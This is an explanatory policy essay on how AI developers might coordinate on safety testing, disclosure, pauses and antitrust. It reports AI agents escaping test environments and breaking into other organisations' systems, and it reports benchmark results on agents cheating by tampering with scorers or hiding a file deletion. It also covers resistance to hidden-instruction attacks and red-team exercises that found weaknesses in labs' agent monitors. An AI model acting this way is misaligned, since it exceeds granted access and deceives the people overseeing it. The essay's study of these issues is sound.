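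The reported haste didn't involve the competitor clause. Competition can weaken a company's precautions without any change to its written promises, and outsiders may not notice until an accident occurs. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents before they signed the accord. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

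By early December, the accord's signatories had agreed on dates for their first steps, and Anthropic had begun work with embedded evaluators. Ten weeks is too short to tell whether the new controls work or whether a company would keep them after a rival stopped.

Outsiders can also try to hold a developer to account in court. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the company broke a Californian computer fraud law. They argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. If the court agrees, OpenAI could be liable for such an accident whether or not its rivals had taken better precautions.

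## Shared testing when one developer is missing

Testing several developers' models in the same way may reveal problems earlier than a lawsuit, which can expose a company's precautions only after something has gone wrong. Testing can also start before every developer agrees to take part. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot exercise on the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might act against their makers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Musk's company did not take part.

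### What survives one absence

Shared testing has four possible benefits, and they don't depend equally on full attendance.

A developer that takes part in shared testing learns about its own model. In March 2026, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could fix them whether or not any rival had accepted a similar test. If one of five developers stays out, the other four lose none of this benefit, and the fifth can still test its model privately.

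Results also become comparable when testers ask every model the same questions. Five developers allow ten pairwise comparisons, and six remain if one developer is missing. Those six are as good as before, but a customer choosing between the missing developer and any other has no comparable results.

Tests can also show rivals that a developer has the safeguards it promised. In the earlier five-player game, contributing was worthwhile only if each of the other four was at least 74% likely to contribute. If tests proved that three of them had contributed, a 30% chance of the fourth contributing would be enough. Partial testing can support cooperation even under a veto structure, unless the developer that refuses testing seems almost certain to refuse the safeguards too.

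Of the benefits of shared testing, public knowledge about every model in use is the most vulnerable to a single refusal. People can't know that all the leading models have passed a test if one of them hasn't taken it. The untested model may also be the one most likely to do badly, since a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to refuse. But the public can sometimes still learn about that model, either by drawing conclusions from the refusal or by having somebody test it without the developer's help.

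### What silence reveals

In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) independently explained why a refusal to publish can be as informative as a bad result. Both studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it if they choose.

Suppose five developers have tested their models for safety and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Customers know these five scores but not whose they are, and they assume that a developer that stays silent about its score has the average score of all the silent ones.

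| Scores of the silent developers | What customers assume | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | The developers with 90 and 70 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | The developer with 50 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | The developer with 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Only the developer with the worst score stays silent, and customers correctly infer that score, so its refusal voids none of the benefit of public information.

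The argument holds only if customers know that the developer has a result and notice when it doesn't publish. Developers must also be unable to fake results, and publishing must have no downside for them. Everyone must agree on which results are good, and the developer must care what customers think.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

If publishing is a burden, a developer with a decent result may keep quiet too. Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and publishing hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points of reputation. If all developers scoring below some cutoff stay silent, customers assume a silent developer scored half the cutoff. A developer at the cutoff is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so its score minus 10 must equal half its score, which puts the cutoff at 20.

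| Cost of publishing, in points | Who stays silent | What customers assume about them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a developer scoring 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those scoring below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those scoring below 60 | 30 |
| 50 | Everyone | 50 |

Costly testing has a similar effect, because a silent developer may not have run the test. Suppose that publishing is free but customers think there is only a 75% chance that a developer has a result. Developers scoring below 33 can then stay silent, and customers can't distinguish them from untested ones. Half of the silent developers have a poor result and half have none, and customers rate them all at 33. Companies that signed a joint pledge to run the test could no longer pass as untested, even if they remained free to decide whether to publish.

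Testing creates some risks that are hard to compensate for with money. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that an outside testing company, Irregular, misconfigured a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. An examiner that knows several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

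Ambiguous results weaken the argument further, because a developer can't prove that it did well if readers disagree about what counts as a good result. A model that is good at finding software flaws may please customers and alarm a government. If a developer keeps its results on this skill private, it might be hiding either a weak product or a dangerous one.

### Two rivals test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic ran into this problem in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests and published their findings in August. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often but gave more false answers. Readers who want a cautious model could rank the two companies differently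 from readers who want a helpful one, even though both are using the same figures.

Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more likely than Claude to go along with simulated misuse. A company can learn from a rival's tests because its own may miss faults they were not built to find.

Only one of the ten possible pairs among five developers took part, but both companies in that pair still learned about their models. Each company chose its own tests, which made the results harder to compare than if one examiner had tested both companies' models. The exercise also covered models already on sale, so it gave neither company much assurance about what the other was building.

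### The government's voluntary review

A government can examine models before release and see several companies' results at once. The White House framework of August 2026 arose from President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which lets developers give the government a model up to 30 days before its public release. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the order as ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

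The government had already been reviewing models. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in advance. In June, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls, then worked with the company on security before allowing the models back. After that, a developer might hesitate to refuse even a voluntary review.

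One refusal would not stop the government from reviewing the other developers' models, and each of those developers could still learn from its own review. But the public learns little from these reviews. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, and the June order allows the government to classify the method for deciding which models are covered. According to Nolan, the framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said it defined neither term clearly.

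This secrecy defeats the disclosure argument. When a company releases a model without mentioning a review, outsiders can't tell whether the company refused a review, passed one quietly or had a model that didn't qualify for one. They also can't readily tell how many reviews have taken place under the framework.

Critics from different political camps object to the unpublished criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears heavy regulation, calls the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The government has a defensible reason to keep the test questions private, since a published list of dangerous tasks could help attackers and let developers train their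 models to pass. It could still disclose which models it had examined and what standard it applied.

The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Once these models are capable enough, their absence matters more for misuse than the absence of any others. Smaller companies that publish weights complain that customers may prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Some of these companies don't know whether they could submit a model.

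### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work in a developer's offices can see unreleased models, as well as decisions that no test of a finished product would reveal. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because bank supervisors answer to a regulator, while evaluators under a voluntary agreement depend on the company for access.

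Anthropic has partly put its promise into practice. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

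OpenAI's progress is less clear. ABC News reports that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before addressing AI safety. In October, METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found a number of new ones. The exercise doesn't show that OpenAI has adopted the ongoing arrangement Altman endorsed, because Anthropic had allowed a similar one six months before it promised to embed anyone.

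METR's early work at Anthropic shows how much a company can share with an evaluator while withholding it from everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters to rivals because it helps determine whether Anthropic's promises to delay apply yet. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

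Evidence that would reassure rivals could therefore also help them race. In the disclosure argument, this drawback of publishing gives even a careful company a reason to stay silent. An evaluator can reduce the problem by reading everything and publishing only a conclusion, provided that rivals trust its judgement. METR also kept the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings relied on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous even to researchers at both organisations, so publishing it in full would not have settled the matter.

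### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, while saying in its own announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic's business.

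Pooled funding would survive one developer's refusal to pay. If five developers each paid a fifth of an evaluator's budget and one withdrew, the other four could cover the full budget by paying 25% more each. Pooling would also give the evaluator less reason to fear offending any one developer. A developer that paid nothing could still read the published reports, so the fund would suffer from ordinary free riding, like the farmers' drainage fund.

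Money can also reach an evaluator indirectly. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes this money as unrestricted donations and says the group took nothing directly from AI companies. Disclosure lets readers judge the risk of bias but doesn't remove that risk.

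Independence would matter less if outsiders could check the work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Two companies could therefore both let evaluators in, as their chief executives had promised, and still produce reports that nobody can compare.

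### Testing without a joint pledge

Once a model is on sale, an outsider can often test it without asking its developer to join anything. The security company Gray Swan does this for its public tracker, launched on 1 December 2026. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish every result.

One of the tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A model's score is the share of runs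 in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table gives some of the results for the 20 models tested.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
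| Grok 4.7 | Musk's company | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be due to chance.

Musk's company took no part in METR's pilot, and its model came second to last in the table. That ranking doesn't show that the company stayed away because it had something to hide, since Google took part and one of its models did worse. The results for Google's two models also differ by a factor of nearly eight, so whether a developer joins a shared exercise is a poor guide to how any particular model performs.

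The ranking also depends on the hazard. Another test measures whether attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. Two Gemini 4 models were the most resistant, failing in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases over a series of 15 attacks, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed in 94.3%. If developers could choose which results to publish, Google might publish only this test and OpenAI only the one on cheating, and both would look good.

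Scores from different examiners are hard to combine. Britain's AISI also tests models for cheating, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports finding it in all of its capability tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated 12.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1% in hacking tasks with 475 runs per model. Anthropic's model did better than OpenAI's, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. The two examiners tested different models on different tasks, so their results don't conflict, but they can't be put in one table.

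Gray Swan's independence is also open to question. Its co-founder and chief technical adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board and chairs its safety and security committee, according to Datadog's *Zico Kolter*. OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It worked with Nvidia on 12 further tests, but Nvidia's model still got the worst score for hidden instructions.

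Outsiders can download the results for each model and environment, but they can't rerun the tests because Gray Swan keeps the questions private to prevent developers from training on them. A second examiner with its own private questions would be a useful check, and could start without a pledge from any developer.

The tracker can largely replace an absent developer's cooperation when the public wants to know about a model already in use, but it gives rivals much less assurance about what that developer is training or running internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were using unreleased models, which a company like Gray Swan can't test unless the developer gives it access.

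## Requiring fewer than all developers

A shared testing programme can begin with whichever companies give examiners access. A slowdown is harder to start this way, because a company that slows down wants to know which rivals will do the same. Many treaties address this with a participation threshold, the number or combination of parties that must join before the agreement binds anyone. A party that signs early takes little risk, since it has no obligations until enough others have joined.

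### Setting the threshold

Suppose an agreement among five developers takes effect once a set number have joined. Every developer then gains 10, including any outsiders, and each member gives up 3. If too few join, nobody gives up anything. The table shows one developer's expected payoffs if each of the other four is 90% likely to join.

| Members required (of 5) | Chance of taking effect if all five are 90% likely to join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
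|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 4.59 | 0 |
| 4 | 92% | 6.63 | 6.56 |
| 3 | 99% | 6.97 | 9.48 |

When the agreement needs all five developers, each one joins because refusing would forfeit the whole benefit. When four are enough, joining makes little difference to a developer. When three are enough, a developer does better by staying out, because the agreement will probably take effect anyway. The 99% in the bottom row therefore wouldn't last. Once developers realised they could leave the work to others, they would be much less than 90% likely to join.

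### An experiment on opting out

In *Not It*, McEvoy tested how people behave when a coalition can succeed without all of them. Groups of ten students had 60 seconds in each round to join a coalition or publicly opt out, and could see how many others had joined or opted out. Each member's contribution was worth 3 experimental dollars to all ten players. The coalition formed only if it reached the smallest size at which its members would profit, and otherwise nobody paid.

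| | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of contributing | 7 | 15.08 |
| Members required (of 10) | 3 | 6 |
| Member's payoff at that size | 10 | 10.92 |
| Outsider's payoff at that size | 17 | 26 |
| Everyone's payoff if no coalition forms | 8 | 8 |
| Rounds in which a coalition formed | 96% | 62% |
| Average size of the coalitions that formed | 4.26 | 6.19 |
| Coalitions with exactly the required number | 30% | 88% |

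In theory, players should hurry to opt out. If the first four players in the high-cost game refuse, the other six get the benefit only if they all join. At least half of the players who decided first, second, third or fourth in that game opted out. In the low-cost game, most early deciders joined, and players who hoped to free ride tended to wait. Groups followed the theory exactly in only 4 of the 52 high-cost rounds and none of the 52 low-cost rounds.

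The required number and the cost rose together, so the experiment can't show which caused the extra failures. McEvoy suggests that some players may have blocked a coalition out of spite, to stop the free riders from profiting. Averaged over all rounds, groups made about four out of ten contributions in both games. If everyone had contributed, each player would have earned 31 in the low-cost game and about 23 in the high-cost one. A threshold set at the lowest profitable level protects members from a loss but forgoes most of the possible gain.

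A developer might likewise announce early that it will not slow down, so that its rivals have to do so instead. This works only if the agreement can take effect without that developer.

### A treaty that needs 44 states and one that needed 11

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and will enter into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. All of them took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time. In 2025, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it was matching the American position. Such a rule is fragile even among willing states. If each of the 44 were independently 98% likely to ratify, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 41%.

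Much of the treaty's benefit has survived anyway. In the 25 years after it opened for signature, only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons. The treaty's organisation has built about nine-tenths of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and this network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The established nuclear powers also had other reasons to stop testing, including the data they already held from about 2,000 earlier explosions. The missing ratifications still weaken the treaty, because inspectors can't demand to visit a suspicious site until it is in force. This matters most for very small explosions, which are hardest to detect from a distance.

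The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a much lower threshold for taking effect. It needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Small consumers could not bring it into force by themselves, and only a state with more than a third of consumption could have blocked it alone. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption.

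Members of the protocol also agreed to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to restrict products that contained them. Countries that stayed out lost export markets, and manufacturers had less to gain by moving to them. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

Combining a membership threshold with trade measures can bring in every developer when neither would do so alone. In the earlier example of accidents at five similar companies, a developer that stays out saves 3 and loses protection worth 2.1, so it gains 0.9 overall. Suppose the agreement binds its members only while at least four belong, and each member imposes a penalty worth 0.3 on any outsider, perhaps by refusing to buy its products. If four have joined, none of them wants to leave, since leaving would end the agreement. The fifth would face penalties totaling 1.2, more than the 0.9 it gains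 by staying out, so it joins too.

The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for most uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, and customs officers can inspect a shipment of refrigerators more easily than an AI service delivered from abroad over the internet.

### Which developers an agreement needs

A threshold based on the number of companies would work poorly for AI, because four small developers could bring an agreement into force while the company with the most capable model stayed outside. A threshold based on shares of computing power would avoid this, much as the Montreal Protocol used shares of the consumption of ozone-depleting substances.

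An agreement on accident safeguards does not depend on any single company if the developers are similar and the danger is a few per cent, as the earlier calculations showed. An agreement to prevent misuse needs every developer that publishes the weights of a model as capable as the closed ones. A slowdown needs every developer that could otherwise overtake the members before it ends. If the slowdown costs members six months of progress, a company two months behind the leaders must join, but a company a year behind can stay out.

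Several American companies have models near the frontier, so a long slowdown would need all of them. Musk had pointedly not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, as Berkowitz notes, so one obstacle seemed to shrink when he endorsed a slower pace. Chinese developers are harder to include because American law and pressure from American customers and employees have little influence on them.

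### How far a lead over China stretches

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If they are four months ahead and stop completely, a rival that keeps its own pace catches up in four months. If they continue at half speed, the rival takes eight months to catch up, but they still lose four months of progress. Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer without increasing the total delay.

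*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei said in December he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. China could therefore block a complete pause by refusing to join, but it would only limit a slowdown.

*America First* questions whether the United States needs China's agreement. Chinese developers rely partly on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. If most of their progress comes from copying public American models, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, even without a treaty. *America First* calls this speculation and proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model's ability comes from American models.

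A simple calculation shows why that share matters. Let L be the lead in months, s the leaders' speed as a fraction of normal, and d the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying and slows in step with the leaders. The follower's speed is then (1 − d) + d × s, so it gains (1 − d) × (1 − s) months of progress on the leaders each month. It catches up after

L ÷ [(1 − d) × (1 − s)] months

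The leaders give up 1 − s months of progress in each of those months, so the total delay is L ÷ (1 − d).

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Delay available with a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 75% | 16 months |
| 100% | No limit |

The second row resembles Gan's model of two countries, in which the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

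If American companies could block copying altogether, they might gain more. A follower that had relied on copying for half its progress would slow to half speed unless it found a substitute, and the leaders could then stay at half speed indefinitely without losing their lead. According to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, Amodei wants tighter limits on distillation, exports of advanced chips and access to model weights.

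The evidence from 2026 points to a large gap between the US and China in computing power and a small one in model quality. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* calls the democracies' lead in computing substantial. An analysis that Anthropic cites, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, puts the Chinese chip maker Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In November, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind in general capability.

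Such a small lag with so little domestic hardware suggests that Chinese developers get outside help. Anthropic points to smuggled chips, American computing power accessed through data centres abroad, and distillation. Of these, only distillation would slow if American models advanced more slowly, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much it contributes. *America First* acknowledges that Chinese teams have also invented techniques that American companies now use, so they can make some progress alone.

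*America First* also suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to advance internally. That would preserve their lead but would not prevent accidents with unreleased models such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

China has little reason to join an agreement designed to keep it behind. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that Chinese experts think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. According to ABC News, Amodei's September essay describes a series of international agreements, from easier to harder, which may be more promising because the easier ones demand less. The most feasible is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A country gives up almost nothing by joining this ban, whether it is ahead or behind in AI. Joint standards for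 testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

### Conditional pauses, pledges and bonuses

An open letter in 2023 asked all AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that the companies weren't confident others would follow. Another reason, according to Amodei, is that the 2023 models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. Later proposals try to solve the confidence problem by making each commitment depend on a test result or on other people's commitments.

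Felstead describes coordinated pausing, a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers investigate and reduce the danger, then resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Members give up nothing until a test reveals a problem, and the pause covers only the models that might share it.

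This makes the scheme easier to join than an open-ended slowdown. But a company in second place loses less from a joint pause than the leader does, and might even welcome a failed test that stopped the leader. Every member also has a reason to avoid tests it expects to fail, so someone other than the developers would have to choose and run the tests.

Even if their company refused to commit, researchers could each pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for a fixed number of months once enough researchers across the industry had made the same pledge. An organiser could keep the names private and publish only the totals, so that nobody would risk their job before the pledge took effect.

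If the pledge needed 500 researchers overall, they might all come from three companies, and the other developers would gain an advantage. Requiring 100 at each of five companies would let the staff of any one company block it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* spoke publicly but did not promise to stop work. Researchers who walked out could lose their jobs, and foreign staff might lose their right to stay in the country. The pledge would also achieve less as AI took over more of the research.

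**Dominant assurance contracts.** The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed these in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). A sponsor promises a bonus to everyone who accepts a contract if too few others accept it. The earlier example had five players who must all contribute, with a benefit of 10, a cost of 3 and a full refund. With a bonus of 1, the payoffs become:

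| This player's choice | All the others accept | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 7 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Accepting is now strictly better in both columns, whereas with only a refund the player was indifferent in the second. Failure is no longer an equilibrium, because anyone who refused would do better by accepting and collecting the bonus. If all five accept, the sponsor pays no bonuses.

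The bonus is less effective when four members are enough. Failure is still not an equilibrium, but once four have accepted, the fifth gets 10 by staying out and 7 by joining. A small bonus also won't persuade a developer that values the agreement at only 2, since that developer would lose 1 if everyone accepted. If each of the five is independently 90% likely to want the agreement, and only those that want it accept, a contract that requires all five fails 41% of the time, and the sponsor pays an average of about 1.5 bonuses per attempt. A company that was certain a rival would refuse could also accept just to collect the money.

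### Paying a holdout

The members could instead pay an unwilling developer to join, but an indispensable developer can ask for far more than joining costs it. Suppose four developers each value an agreement at 10, the fifth values it at 2, and complying costs each of the five 3. The table shows the range of possible payments from the four to the fifth, using the voided share of 21% where the agreement can go ahead without the fifth.

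| Rule | Least the fifth would accept | Most the other four would pay |
|---|---|---|
| All five must join | 1 | 28 |
| Four are enough | 2.6 | 8.4 |

When all five must join, the fifth developer needs a payment of 1 to cover its loss, but it can demand up to 28 because each of the other four gains 7 only if it signs. When four are enough, the others would each gain 4.9 without it and 7 with it, so its signature is worth only 2.1 to each of them, or 8.4 in total. The lower threshold removes most of the fifth developer's bargaining power, but it also raises the minimum payment that developer would accept, because it now gets some protection without joining.

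Russia benefited from this kind of position under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty. To take effect, the protocol had to be ratified by at least 55 countries, including industrialised ones that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with about 36%, stayed out. Without Russia's 17%, the remaining industrialised countries could reach only about 47%, so Russia could decide whether the treaty took effect. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Putin publicly linked the two.

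Payments can also bring new members into an agreement that is already working. In 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol created a fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, and both soon did. Because the protocol was already in force without them, neither country could demand a payment equal to the value of the whole treaty.

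A payment to an AI developer could be computing power, safety tools or money. Once one company had received it, others would have reason to pretend to be reluctant, the problem Mailath and Postlewaite identified. A leading developer that paid a rival to slow down would also look much like a company paying a competitor not to compete. A government could make the payment with less legal risk.

### What competition law allows

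Even without payments, an agreement to slow down might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms (the "rule of reason"), but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court might treat a joint pause the same way, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

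The risk depends on the form of the arrangement. For each version of coordinated pausing, the table gives Felstead's assessment and the effect of a refusal.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | If one developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | The others can still pause |
| Each company contracts separately with a common auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Intermediate | The other contracts can continue |
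| The companies agree to pause together | High | It depends on the participation threshold |
| A law requires the pause | Low | A company under that law has to comply, but a foreign one may not |

Felstead observes that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties, also help to prove that the companies made an illegal agreement. The companies can't count on safety as a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks that fall mainly on outsiders. But companies that relied on this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

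The first case came in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The alleged victims include paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Similar statements don't prove an agreement, and the executives had not settled how slow the pace should be. But the suit may discourage companies from publicly offering to slow down if their rivals do, and they need such offers to build trust.

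AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging," the administration means building barriers against competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they want safety talks to go ahead in another form.

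The most detailed objection comes from Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but says an antitrust waiver would let a few dominant companies write them, and calls the result a cartel. His main precedent is the US credit rating system. In 1975, regulators gave three rating firms official status without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

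Gomez has a commercial interest, since his company competes with those seeking the waiver. His example concerns the choice of evaluators more than the pace of research. But the objection applies strongly to an agreement that a few leading developers can start without the rest. If members penalised outsiders, as in the Montreal Protocol, they could use safety as a pretext for excluding smaller rivals. Published standards, membership open to any developer that meets them, and a government role in setting penalties would reduce this risk.

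A full antitrust exemption may be unnecessary. Almost none of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted Congress to write one. The most common view was that existing law can distinguish real safety work from collusion, but that official guidance would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a competition lawyer likewise argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate over a waiver suggests. The two agencies were updating their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

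A law that required the slowdown would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Amodei's November proposal would let a government agency block the training of a model whose capabilities exceeded its safeguards. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation for 2027, when their party takes control of both houses of Congress. The legislation would still need the signature of President Trump, who said in September that he opposed slowing AI development.

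### Slowing down without an agreement

A company that slows down by itself needs neither a participation threshold nor an antitrust waiver. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do this. According to 观察者网, he argued that giving up some performance for reliability and predictability is good business anyway. Altman partly agrees and has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety.

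Both companies have since taken steps alone. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. Parekh reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced these measures, which is weak evidence, from a single morning, that investors did not punish the company for them.

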